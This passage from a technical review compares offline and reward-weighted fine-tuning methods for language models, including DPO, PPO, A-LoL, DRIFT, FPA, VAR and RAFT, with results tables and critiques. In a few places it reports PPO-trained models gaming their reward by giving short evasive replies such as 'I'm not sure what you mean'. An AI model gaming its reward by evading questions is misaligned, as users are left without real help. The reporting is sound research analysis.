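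When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, the weight those answers get in training depends on the normaliser. Mu and colleagues divide each exponential weight by the group's average, so even an all-wrong group has an average weight of 1, and the model trains on its wrong answers as if they were ordinary demonstrations. Oh and colleagues avoid this by discarding every problem whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

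Training a neural network on one response also makes it more likely to write similar ones, including some that nobody sampled, so coverage extends somewhat beyond exact matches. This can help or hurt. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), training models only on the preferred response of each pair also raised the likelihood of the rejected responses.

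### A controlled comparison

Tajwar and colleagues varied three properties that named algorithms usually combine: whether training uses on-policy samples, how many updates it makes on each sample, and whether it applies a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of a poor response. PPO uses on-policy samples, makes several updates on each, and applies a negative gradient. RWR and best-of-K have no negative gradient, whether they run on fixed data or in rounds. DPO and IPO, a related method with a squared-error loss, are contrastive. They raise the probability of one response in a pair relative to the other, so they apply a negative gradient even on fixed data.

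In the simplest test, a bandit problem, a transformer with 0.9 million parameters reads one token and writes ten from a vocabulary of 100. The reward is the average of the ten tokens' scores. The best token is number 70 under one reward function and number 20 under another. The reference policy favours tokens around number 15, and its formula makes token 20 about eight times as likely as token 70. If all ten positions follow that distribution, a response of ten 20s is about a billion times as likely as one of ten 70s.

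With best-of-K in rounds, the model learned faster from smaller, fresher batches under both reward functions. Stale samples slowed learning badly when the peak was at token 70, but only mildly when it was at token 20.

On fixed data, IPO beat both RWR and best-of-K, but its lead over RWR shrank when the reward peak was close to the reference policy. Adding a term that lowers the probability of the losing responses raised best-of-K to about IPO's level. That term has no lower bound, so it was applied only to responses above a probability threshold. In an even simpler setup with one-token responses, best-of-K beat IPO when the reward peaked among likely responses.

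The next tests used language models and rewards based on response length. Min Length rewarded shorter responses. In Mode Length, the ideal length was 203, the dataset average, which the reference model already tended to produce. Skew Length also rewarded shorter responses, but 95% of the responses in its preference data had been truncated, so the data no longer resembled the reference model's output. The team used each method to train against a learned reward model and tracked the true length of the responses.

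PPO sampled between 64 and 256 responses at a time and made one pass over them in minibatches of 64. Sampling fewer responses at a time gave better results in Min Length and Skew Length but made almost no difference in Mode Length. The same was true for RWR and for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method that makes one update per sample.

The paper's appendix gives final results and time to convergence, with the spread in brackets:

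| Method | Bandit reward, peak at 70 | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed data | 0.82 (0.04), 1.7 h | 1.0 (0.0), 1.3 h | 11.8 (14.0), 0.12 h |
| RWR in rounds | 0.88 (0.01), 0.12 h | 65.5 (36.7), 15.5 h | 15.8 (9.3), 15.5 h |
| PPO | 0.92 (0.01), 0.93 h | 20.5 (25.4), 4.84 h | 15.8 (11.1), 7.26 h |
| DPO or IPO on fresh samples | 0.92 (0.01), 0.12 h | 1.0 (0.0), 0.4 h | 0.0 (0.0), 0.4 h |

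A higher reward is better in the bandit, and a shorter response is better in the two length tasks. Fresh samples and negative gradients each helped, and combining them worked best. Which helped more depended on the task. RWR with fresh samples beat fixed-data IPO in the bandit, but fixed-data DPO easily beat RWR in Min Length.

RWR also took more than three times as long as PPO in Min Length and twice as long in Skew Length, where the two methods performed equally well in the end. A simpler loss saves little if the method has to generate text for longer.

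I would not read too much into the exact gap between RWR and PPO, though.

The spreads in Min Length are wide. RWR also sampled only one response per prompt, where Best-of-K sampled 4 or 10, so RWR weighted responses to different prompts against each other.

PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, thanks to its clipping. In Min Length, best-of-K improved when it went from one update per sample to two, but many more updates made it worse. Best-of-K has no clipping, so repeated training on old samples pulls the model back towards the policy that generated them.

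The last tests used realistic preferences. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions with simulated human preferences, a separate gold reward model labelled responses from the reference model, Pythia-1.4B. Fresher samples raised the gold reward for both RWR and REINFORCE. On fixed data, DPO improved the gold reward more than supervised training on the preferred responses did, and the same happened with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the larger UltraFeedback dataset.

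However, negative gradients can also lower the likelihood of preferred responses. DPO did this on AlpacaFarm, where probability shifted from both the preferred and rejected responses to responses outside the dataset, which may be better or worse. On UltraFeedback, where the paired responses differed more, DPO raised the likelihood of the preferred ones.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

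Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises. Weighted fine-tuning on fixed data minimises the forward direction, which they call mode-covering. PPO minimises the reverse direction, which they call mode-seeking because the model may settle on one group of good responses and ignore the others.

Suppose the good answers to a prompt are "left left" and "right right". The target gives each of them a probability of 0.49 and each of the two mixed answers 0.01. Suppose also that a weak model must choose its two words independently. Under the mode-covering solution, the model chooses "left" half the time in each position, so half its answers are mixed and therefore bad. Under the mode-seeking solution, it gives the same good answer about 95% of the time and a mixed answer about 5% of the time.

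A large language model can represent far more than this, but the two objectives also differ in how they move probability during training. The paper derives the first gradient step for a model with a separate parameter for each response. Applied to the four responses from the previous section at β = 1, it gives:

| Response | Reward | Current probability | Target | Mode-covering push | Mode-seeking push |
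|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.31 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| D | 3 | 0.10 | 0.43 | +0.33 | +0.20 |

The mode-covering push on an answer is its target probability minus its current probability. The mode-seeking push is its current probability times its advantage. The mode-seeking push is stronger than the mode-covering one on A, a common bad answer. It also raises C as much as D, even though D has the larger advantage, because the model writes C twice as often as D.

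Mode-seeking explains how a model can quickly abandon common bad answers, but not how it finds rare good ones. If D's current probability were 0.001, its mode-seeking push would be tiny. Resampling is the more likely explanation. In the bandit, a response with three tokens near 70 can be the best of its batch. Once the model has learned to write such responses, the next batch will contain some with four or five of these tokens.

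The label also fits RWR in rounds less well than it fits PPO. The paper's proof assumes that weighted training on fresh samples maximises the KL-penalised reward, but with exponential weights, an on-policy step follows the gradient of a different objective, the expected value of $\exp(r/\beta)$.

### When fixed data can be enough

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that supervised training on fixed data can work well when high-reward responses are already likely under the reference model. When those responses are rare, training on fixed data does less well, and fresh samples and negative gradients matter more.

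A team can check this before committing to a method by sampling perhaps 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and counting the prompts with no good response. The check is only as reliable as the scorer, and it is easier in mathematics, where a program can compare answers, than in open-ended chat. The study didn't vary the quality of the reward model.

### Fixed data for mathematical reasoning

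Oh and colleagues tested fixed data on a task where the condition roughly holds. They sampled 8 solutions to each of about 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and kept only the problems with both right and wrong solutions, so each had at least one correct solution to learn from.

One approach starts from an offline policy-gradient method that gives correct solutions a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The method multiplies each solution's gradient by its reward and by its current probability, adjusted for length, so a wrong solution has less effect on training as it becomes less likely.

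This slowing effect starts too late. Right and wrong solutions share many steps, so lowering the probability of a wrong solution also lowers the probability of steps that right solutions need. In one long training run, the probabilities of right and wrong solutions fell together, and accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 training steps.

Future Policy Approximation (FPA) replaces the current probability in the weight with an estimate of what it will be later in training. It takes the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, and extends their movement away from the reference model:

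$$h_{\text{future}} = h_\theta + \alpha\,(h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}})$$

Extrapolation reduces the weight of a wrong solution earlier if that solution is becoming less likely. With $\alpha = 2$, extrapolating from step 5,000 cut the KL divergence from the actual model at step 20,000 from 12.69 to 0.67.

The average accuracies over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Model | Before training | Supervised, correct solutions only | DPO | Offline policy gradient | FPA |
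|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 40.8 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

Over three random seeds on Qwen3-4B-Base, FPA averaged 50.9%, DPO 47.0% and the offline policy gradient 46.7%. FPA's lead was smaller in programming, where it averaged 41.6% over three benchmarks and the offline policy gradient averaged 40.8%.

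Training on fixed data also compared well with online training. On two H200 GPUs, FPA reached 73% on the MATH500 benchmark in about three hours, including one hour to generate the data. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, took about 17 hours to reach the same score.

These results support only part of the condition. Fixed data was enough to compete with online training, but having good responses in the data didn't make negative gradients unnecessary. Supervised training on correct solutions gained only 2 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, while FPA gained 13. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the paper reports tuning sweeps for DPO and the other preference methods but not for the supervised baseline. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised training did as well as DPO. The gap may also be specific to fixed data, since Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, which trains only on winning responses but keeps sampling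 new responses, performed close to GRPO in mathematics.

### Fixed data for repeated attempts

DRIFT, the method of Mu and colleagues, is a closer test of weighted fine-tuning because all its weights are positive. It trains a model to correct itself. The model gets up to five attempts at each problem, with a message such as "Incorrect. Please think again" after each wrong answer. Online training takes a lot of compute here because every update needs new conversations.

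The method separates sampling from training:

1. The reference model generates 16 conversations for each problem.
2. Each conversation gets a return $R$. A success on attempt $L$ earns $0.9^{L-1}$, a failure earns 0, and repeated answers incur a penalty.
3. The weight is $\exp(R/\beta)$ with β = 0.1, divided by the average over the problem's 16 conversations.
4. Supervised training applies the weight to the final answer only, with the earlier attempts as context.

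Step 4 departs from the derivation, which would weight the whole conversation. It does so because every attempt before the last one in a successful conversation is wrong, and training on those attempts gave lower accuracy and a less smooth learning curve.

With these settings, a success on the first attempt counts about 2.7 times as much as one on the second, and about 22,000 times as much as a failure with no repeated answers. DRIFT therefore nearly discards the failures in a group that has both successes and failures.

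The main comparison was with UFO, an online reinforcement-learning method for the same task. The scores are averages over six mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, and a problem counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds:

| Model | Before training | Same data, all weights 1 | DRIFT | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.4 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.8 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
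| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.1 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

DRIFT scored within half a point of online training on all three models. Its training time stayed close to that of supervised training as the number of attempts grew, while UFO's rose steeply.

The condition from Tajwar and colleagues fits this result well, because good responses were plentiful. About 74% of the reference model's sampled conversations succeeded. The scoring rule also inflates every method's scores on multiple-choice questions, because a model can work through the options by elimination. Mu and colleagues observed this with UFO on a chemistry question.

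The table doesn't show how much the exponential weights contribute. The equal-weight baseline also trains on failed conversations, so DRIFT's lead over it combines the benefit of removing failures with the benefit of favouring early successes. A baseline trained on all successful conversations with equal weights would separate the two.

Two experiments on the 3-billion-parameter model tested the effect of adding fresh samples, keeping the total at 200 training steps. Generating new conversations from the half-trained model after 100 steps raised the average from 60.5% to 61.2%. Switching from DRIFT to UFO at the same point did better, beating UFO alone by 2.3 points, but starting with equally weighted supervised training brought no such gain. For a team that can do some online training, a fixed batch may therefore be most useful as the first stage.

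## Training in one pass over a fixed dataset: A-LoL and later methods

DRIFT trains on a fixed batch that the reference model must first generate. A-LoL, the offline method of Baheti and colleagues, needs only one existing scored response per prompt. It generates new responses only to fit a baseline and check progress.

### The procedure

1. Fine-tune a model on the dataset in the usual way. This is the reference model, and a copy of it becomes the policy.
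2. Have the reference model answer each prompt in a small validation set once, and score the answers with the reward model.
3. Freeze the reference model and attach a value head, a small network that reads its last hidden layer. Train the head with a squared-error loss to predict those scores from the prompts alone.
4. Score every response in the training set and subtract the predicted value for its prompt. The difference is the advantage.
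5. Discard every response with a negative advantage.
6. Draw training examples from the rest with probability proportional to their advantage. For each one, multiply the gradient of the log-likelihood by the advantage and by a clipped importance weight.
7. Stop when the policy's answers to the validation prompts stop gaining reward.

In Baheti and colleagues' main experiment, the whole procedure finished sooner than plain supervised training, which took about a day. Training the value head took about 10 minutes and computing advantages for 143,000 responses took 4 hours, but discarding responses saved more time than this by cutting the number of training steps from 9,000 to 6,093.

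A-LoL's weak point is its value head, which was trained on only 280 scored answers. If the value head predicts too high a value for some kind of prompt, A-LoL discards good responses to all such prompts.

Step 6 also uses the advantage twice, once to choose examples and once to weight them, so on average a response's influence is proportional to the square of its advantage. For the four responses in the earlier examples, ignoring the importance weight, this moves the target from an even split between C and D to one third C and two thirds D.

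### Deriving the gradient

A-LoL treats the whole response as a single action, so there is one reward, one advantage and one importance weight per response. The objective $J$ is the one that Qin and Springenberg start from, the expected reward written as an importance-weighted average over the reference model's responses. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of $J$ is

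$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(x,y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The derivation is exact up to this point. Baheti and colleagues then replace the average over samples from the reference model with an average over the dataset, reasoning that the reference model learned to imitate the dataset.

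This approximation can be rough. In the main experiment, a model with 52 billion parameters had written the responses, while the reference model had 7 billion. Of all the three-word sequences in the preferred test responses, 77% were distinct, compared with 40% in the reference model's answers. (Part of that gap comes from greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token and tends to produce repetitive text.)

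If the dataset came from another model $\mu$, using $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator effectively multiplies each reward by $\mu/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then favours text that is more typical of the dataset than of the reference model, which helps or hurts depending on whether $\mu$ produces better or worse text than the reference model.

The next change replaces the reward with the advantage $A = R - V_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Under exact sampling, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the baseline multiplies $\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero. Discarding negative advantages changes the gradient to that of a different objective, the expected value of $\max(A, 0)$, which assigns zero to both a response slightly below the baseline and a dangerous one.

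### A clip that doesn't stop the update

The final gradient, written for maximisation, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D,\;A>0}\Big[A \cdot \text{clip}\big(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Baheti and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.9$, so the clipped weight lies between 0.1 and 1.9.

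A-LoL's clipped ratio only multiplies the gradient of the log-likelihood, whereas PPO's clip removes the gradient once a good token's ratio passes the upper limit. If a good response is now ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, A-LoL still raises its probability, with a weight of 1.9 times its advantage.

The clip in A-LoL limits the size of each step but not the total drift from the reference policy, which is limited by the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of checkpoint. Baheti and colleagues write more broadly that the clip discourages big changes from the reference policy. They also describe A-LoL as a form of one-step PPO on a fixed dataset, which it does resemble, though it never replaces the source model in its importance weight.

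That choice matters because, as with iw-SFT, small changes per token compound over a whole response. Making each of 200 tokens 1% more likely gives a ratio of about 7.3, and an average increase of 0.32% per token is enough to reach the upper limit of 1.9. During training, 66% of whole-response ratios were above the upper limit and 23% were below the lower one. The importance weight for nearly nine in ten responses was therefore either 1.9, if the response had become more likely since training began, or 0.1, if it had become less likely.

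A clip like PPO's would have excluded about two thirds of the responses, so a weight that stays bounded but nonzero is more practical here. However, this weight creates a feedback loop, because responses the model has already learned get up to 19 times the weight of those it has become less likely to produce.

### The four variants

| Variant | What multiplies the gradient of the log-likelihood |
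|---|---|
| A-LoL | Advantage × one clipped ratio for the whole response |
| A-LoL (reference-free) | Advantage |
| A-LoL sequence | Advantage × a separate clipped ratio for each token |
| A-LoL KL | Advantage − β |

The reference-free variant sets the importance weight to 1, which makes it ordinary weighted fine-tuning with the positive-advantage rule.

Despite its name, A-LoL sequence uses a separate ratio for each token. This doesn't follow from the derivation, in which the ratio is a product over all tokens, but it avoids most of the clipping. Only 19% of token ratios were above the upper limit and 5% below the lower one, so about three quarters kept their original values.

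A-LoL KL replaces the importance weight with a penalty, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference probability doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it disappears when the penalty is differentiated, leaving the gradient of the log-likelihood times $A - \beta$. The penalty therefore raises the baseline by $\beta$ and does not measure drift. A real KL estimate would need samples from the current policy. Any response with an advantage between 0 and $\beta$ gets a negative weight, so its loss has no lower bound. This probably explains why the variant was unstable. Its validation reward fell towards the end of the main experiment, and it degenerated completely on a commonsense-reasoning task.

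### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

The main test used the Helpful and Harmless Assistant (HHA) dataset, in which each conversation ends with two candidate responses and a label for the one people preferred. Baheti and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned on this data, and trained it further with each of 12 methods, using three random seeds per method. They used QLoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A-LoL used only the preferred responses and discarded about 33% of them, while DPO used both responses in each pair.

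A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters supplied the training rewards, and a larger one scored the best checkpoint of each run on 8,200 test conversations. The figures after ± are spreads across seeds, and diversity is the share of distinct three-word sequences:

| Method | Average reward | Average length (tokens) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred test responses | 50.3 | 46.7 | 0.77 |
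| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.40 |
| Plain supervised training | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 | 0.55 |
| Weighted by raw reward | 54.8 ± 0.4 | 42.7 | 0.62 |
| A-LoL (reference-free) | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 40.7 | 0.65 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 | 0.66 |
| A-LoL sequence | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.73 |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44.0 | 0.64 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 | 0.50 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 | 0.55 |

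Most of A-LoL's gain comes from the advantage. The reference-free variant beat plain supervised training by 4.5 points, and adding the importance weight raised the score by another 0.9, which is not much larger than the spread across seeds. The clearest benefit of token-level weights is diversity. A-LoL sequence, the variant that uses them, came closest to the diversity of the dataset's own responses.

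DPO had the highest average reward, but its validation reward varied more between seeds than that of plain supervised training, and its average response length varied by 5.9 tokens. A-LoL was about as steady as supervised training. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, and reporting the best checkpoint hides any late collapse, including A-LoL KL's.

A-LoL scored higher than DPO on conversations designed to provoke harmful answers (64.3 vs. 60.9) but lower on the basic helpfulness set (50.3 vs. 55.2). DPO's responses were much longer, and some repeated the same sentence until they reached the length limit.

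GPT-4 and human annotators, who compared the text itself, rated DPO less favorably. They compared each model's response with the preferred response from the test data. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it was the same both times. A human verdict counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed.

| Method | Safer, GPT-4 | Safer, people | More helpful, GPT-4 | More helpful, people |
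|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.2% | 53.5% | 41.2% | 47.8% |
| A-LoL | 68.4% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| A-LoL sequence | 73.2% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| A-LoL KL | 66.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

The figures are the shares of comparisons the model won. A-LoL's lower safety figure than DPO's is partly misleading because the human judges often declared ties. A-LoL also lost only 24% of comparisons, while DPO lost 30%.

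The human safety figures come from fewer than 50 comparisons per method, so the ten-point lead of A-LoL sequence over DPO is only about one standard error. GPT-4's helpfulness judgements are firmer, with about 250 comparisons per method and a lead for A-LoL sequence of about three standard errors. The human and GPT-4 judges agreed 72% of the time. Together, the judgements suggest that A-LoL was at least as good as DPO and that the reward model scored DPO too highly because its responses were long.

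### Was the PPO baseline well tuned?

A-LoL beat PPO by more than nine points, but PPO also scored below plain supervised training, which suggests that something went wrong in the PPO training. PPO raised the reference model's score on harmful prompts from 54.8 to 64.0 but gained little or nothing on the helpfulness sets. The PPO model usually apologized for not understanding the question. Results varied very little across seeds, which means that the model learned this behaviour every time.

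Each of Baheti and colleagues' PPO runs took about six days, six times as long as offline training. They tried four learning rates on one seed, used an adaptive KL penalty, and found that batches of 128 responses did worse than batches of 16. Still, 16 responses is a small sample for estimating a policy gradient, and they don't report a search over the KL coefficient or the value network's settings. The validation reward rose for about 2,000 steps and then barely increased.

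They also evaluated a public 6-billion-parameter model that others had trained with PPO on the same data. It scored 37.1 and wrote even shorter answers, averaging 13.3 tokens. But its base model was different and probably weaker, so the comparison doesn't show whether PPO or its tuning was at fault.

The comparison was also uneven because the offline methods trained on up to 143,000 preferred responses from a much larger model, while PPO learned only from responses that its own 7-billion-parameter model generated. A fairer test would start PPO from the checkpoint that plain supervised training produced. The result supports using A-LoL when good responses already exist and there is little time for tuning, but it is weak evidence that A-LoL would beat well-tuned PPO.

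### Learning from poor data

Baheti and colleagues also trained chatbots, using a 355-million-parameter model, on two datasets of Reddit replies, one with 88,000 upvoted replies and the other with 87,000 downvoted ones. The reward was the sum of five scores, each between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, predicted upvotes and varied vocabulary.

| Method | Reward, upvoted data | Reward, downvoted data |
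|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Weighted by raw reward | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| A-LoL | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| A-LoL sequence | 3.28 | 3.18 |
| PPO | 3.06 | 3.06 |

A-LoL did almost as well with the downvoted replies as with the upvoted ones. It discarded 48% of the downvoted replies and 36% of the upvoted ones.

The test is easier than it sounds, though, because the two reference models differ by only 0.06. By this measure, the downvoted replies were hardly worse, and people downvote fluent, polite comments for many reasons. The same five functions also supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, and no person judged the results.

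PPO's score shows that those functions can reward poor replies. Its replies averaged fewer than six tokens, and many were variations on "I'm not sure what you mean". They scored well on fluency, safety and vocabulary but fell below the reference model on engagement and predicted upvotes. PPO could learn to write such replies because it trains on its own text, whereas A-LoL could have learned them only from replies already in the dataset. The PPO run also reused its settings from the HHA experiment.

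A test on Wizard of Wikipedia is more convincing. Speakers in this dataset are supposed to answer from a given passage, but earlier work had found only 24% of the responses faithful to it. Other researchers had rewritten many of them to make a cleaner dataset, FaithDial. A-LoL sequence, trained on the original noisy data, raised total reward on the clean test set from the reference model's 2.52 to 2.88, compared with 2.89 for ordinary supervised training on the clean data. The average faithfulness score, assigned by a classifier, rose from 0.64 to 0.91, still short of the 0.99 from clean data. The trained model also copied shorter passages word for word.

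A-LoL has little to learn from when nearly all the data is bad, because nearly all of it then has a negative advantage. The reward also has to match the real goal. In an early machine-translation trial, A-LoL trained on a similarity score and failed to improve the word-matching measures used to evaluate translations.

### The ablations

In ablations of A-LoL, removing clipping made the importance weights fluctuate so much that the loss soon became NaN. The exact clipping limit mattered much less, since $\varepsilon = 0.9$ did only slightly better than 0.2. Sampling by advantage clearly beat random sampling, and discarding examples with negative advantages also helped.

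To see what the filter was removing, Baheti and colleagues read the 50 preferred responses with the lowest advantages. They judged 26 unsafe and 2 inappropriate, and found none of the other 22 to be of high quality. A preferred response in this dataset is only the better of two, and in some pairs both responses were bad.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the range between supervised fine-tuning and off-policy reinforcement learning by tuning the baseline $V$ in $r - V$. A baseline below every reward makes all the weights positive, as in supervised training, and raising it makes more of them negative. A-LoL fixes the baseline at the reference model's expected reward and discards the examples with negative weights.

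### Reward-weighted conversations

A team can also do without the importance weight and the value head. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, the final version of their paper on learning to clarify, give every message in a conversation the same weight, the reward $r$ of the whole conversation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i r_i \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x_i, \tau_{i,<t})$$

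Here $a_{i,t}$ is the model's message at turn $t$ and $\tau_{i,<t}$ is the conversation so far. The basic method, Refit, uses the raw reward, and Swift uses the standardised reward. Both make a single pass over the data.

Refit also works with a commercial model that offers only ordinary fine-tuning, because copies of an example can replace its weight. A conversation with a reward of 2.3 goes into the dataset twice, and a third time with 30% probability.

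In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions over three turns. A scripted teacher asked for a solution, encouraged the model to think harder and then asked for a final answer. GPT-4o rated each conversation, and its overall rating served as the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues sampled three conversations at different temperatures for each of 500 tasks per dataset. They used six datasets, each with and without having the model reason inside marked sections before answering.

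Swift had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The most informative rival is STaR-GATE, which fine-tunes on the highest-reward conversations with equal weights:

| Accuracy (%) | Original model | STaR-GATE | DPO | Refit | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, with reasoning | 37.7 | 69.9 | 64.7 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| ARC, without | 56.5 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 27.7 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
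| MMLU, without | 30.1 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| MathDial, with reasoning | 0.0 | 4.7 | 14.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| MathDial, without | 0.0 | 10.7 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 9.7 |

ARC and MMLU are multiple-choice benchmarks, and MathDial contains math tutoring problems. Averaged over all six datasets, Swift beat STaR-GATE by 8.6 points with reasoning and 2.1 points without it. Refit beat STaR-GATE by 6.1 points with reasoning and almost nothing without it. Weighting by reward can therefore improve on simple filtering, but not reliably. The standard errors on single datasets are often 2 to 4 points.

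Standardising the rewards helped less than Mukherjee and colleagues expected. They attribute this to the optimizer, which already adapts to the scale of the gradients.

The original model's accuracy on MMLU is surprisingly low for this model, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to state a final answer in the expected form. The ratings from GPT-4o, which training was meant to increase, are consistent with this. On MMLU with reasoning, Swift was right far more often than the original model, but its conversations were rated slightly lower, at 5.59 out of 10 compared with 5.87.

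The same happened when the model could ask clarifying questions. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 10% to 24% with Swift while the average rating fell from 4.89 to 4.67. The paper discusses how its objective differs from those of PPO and GRPO but has no experiments with either, so it gives no evidence on how Refit and Swift compare with online training.

### VAR and its normaliser

Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), the method in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, returns to the exponential weight $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. All its weights are positive, and it needs no clip. Its main novelty is how it estimates $Z$ when the dataset has only one response per prompt. It borrows the responses to the other prompts in a batch of $B$ examples:

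$$\hat Z(x_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_i, y_j)}{\beta}\right)$$

As printed, this formula has a serious problem. An answer to someone else's question is extremely unlikely as an answer to $x_i$. Suppose the response that belongs to the prompt has 50 tokens with an average probability of 0.4 each, and the borrowed responses average 0.1. The first then has a probability of about $10^{-20}$ and each of the others about $10^{-50}$, so the sum is almost entirely the response's own term. Dividing by it cancels the reward and leaves a weight of

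$$w_i \approx \frac{B}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

which is about $6 \times 10^{20}$ for a batch of eight.

Such weights would be unusable for training, so the actual code probably rescales the probabilities, perhaps by averaging over tokens. The reward would then have a weaker effect on the weights. For example, with the same token probabilities, β = 1 and a reward of 0 for the borrowed responses, raising a response's own reward from 1 to 2 would multiply its weight by 1.33, instead of by 2.72 as in the theory. Mu and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over samples for the same prompt.

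VAR's ablation is consistent with the weights having little effect. Average benchmark scores were 67.5 with batches of two, 68.4 with batches of eight, and 68.3 when the reference model supplied separate samples for estimating $Z$.

The paper also argues that clipping makes A-LoL insensitive to small differences in reward. In its example, A-LoL gives responses with rewards of 100 and 99 nearly equal probabilities, whereas VAR gives the better response a probability of 73%. But the example uses raw rewards, which make the probabilities nearly equal with or without clipping. With a baseline of 98.5, the advantages are 1.5 and 0.5, and the better response gets a probability of 75%.

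### How VAR compares with other methods

The VAR team trained Llama and Qwen models on 8,500 preference examples and tested them on the HHA prompts. The same reward model supplied both the training weights and the test scores. With the base Llama-3.1-8B, VAR scored 62.1 and DPO 59.5. With supervised training first, as is usual for DPO, the scores were 68.3 and 68.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, VAR led in both settings, by 2.6 and 5.9 points.

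VAR had a larger advantage in one test judged by GPT-4. When training started from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, VAR's responses beat the dataset's preferred ones 71% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO's. DPO's answers were longer, about twice as long after supervised training, so VAR's higher win rate didn't come from writing more.

A second experiment included A-LoL. For each of 10,000 prompts, the team kept the best of four existing responses and trained on those for two epochs:

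| Average over four benchmarks | Before training | DPO | A-LoL | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.8 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 68.4 |

The large gap on Qwen2.5-7B comes mostly from programming, where VAR scored 68.9 and A-LoL 54.9, and from school mathematics. Every method lowered the model's mathematics score, which was 86.1 before training, 74.3 after VAR and 65.0 after A-LoL.

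Neither set of results includes plain supervised training on the same responses. Without that comparison, the most important one for evaluating VAR, readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the weights. This is especially a problem in the second experiment, which filtered out the weaker responses before weighting the rest.

VAR reached rewards similar to those of GRPO, an online method, in much less training time. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO reached an average reward of 68.2 and took 2 hours 54 minutes per epoch, while VAR reached 67.3 and took 42 minutes. On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO after supervised training scored 60.3 in 3 hours 8 minutes, and VAR scored 61.5 in 37 minutes. The speed-up is about fourfold on Qwen and fivefold on Llama, although the abstract of *RLHF in an SFT Way* claims more than fivefold. VAR's times also leave out the scoring of every prompt against all eight responses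 in its batch, which is done beforehand.

The Llama result is doubtful for another reason. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scored 69.0 when supervised training was followed by DPO and 68.5 when it was followed by VAR. The GRPO run also began with supervised training but ended more than eight points below both, so it was probably poorly tuned. The Qwen result is more credible, and there VAR came within a point of online training in about a quarter of the time.

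## Sampling, ranking and retraining in rounds with RAFT

RAFT, Dong and colleagues' method, samples new responses from the model during training, whereas A-LoL and VAR can only reweight existing ones.

### One round

Training starts from a supervised model and a trained reward model. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a fresh batch of prompts and sample $K$ responses to each from the current model.
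2. Score every response and keep the one with the highest reward for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept responses with the ordinary supervised loss.

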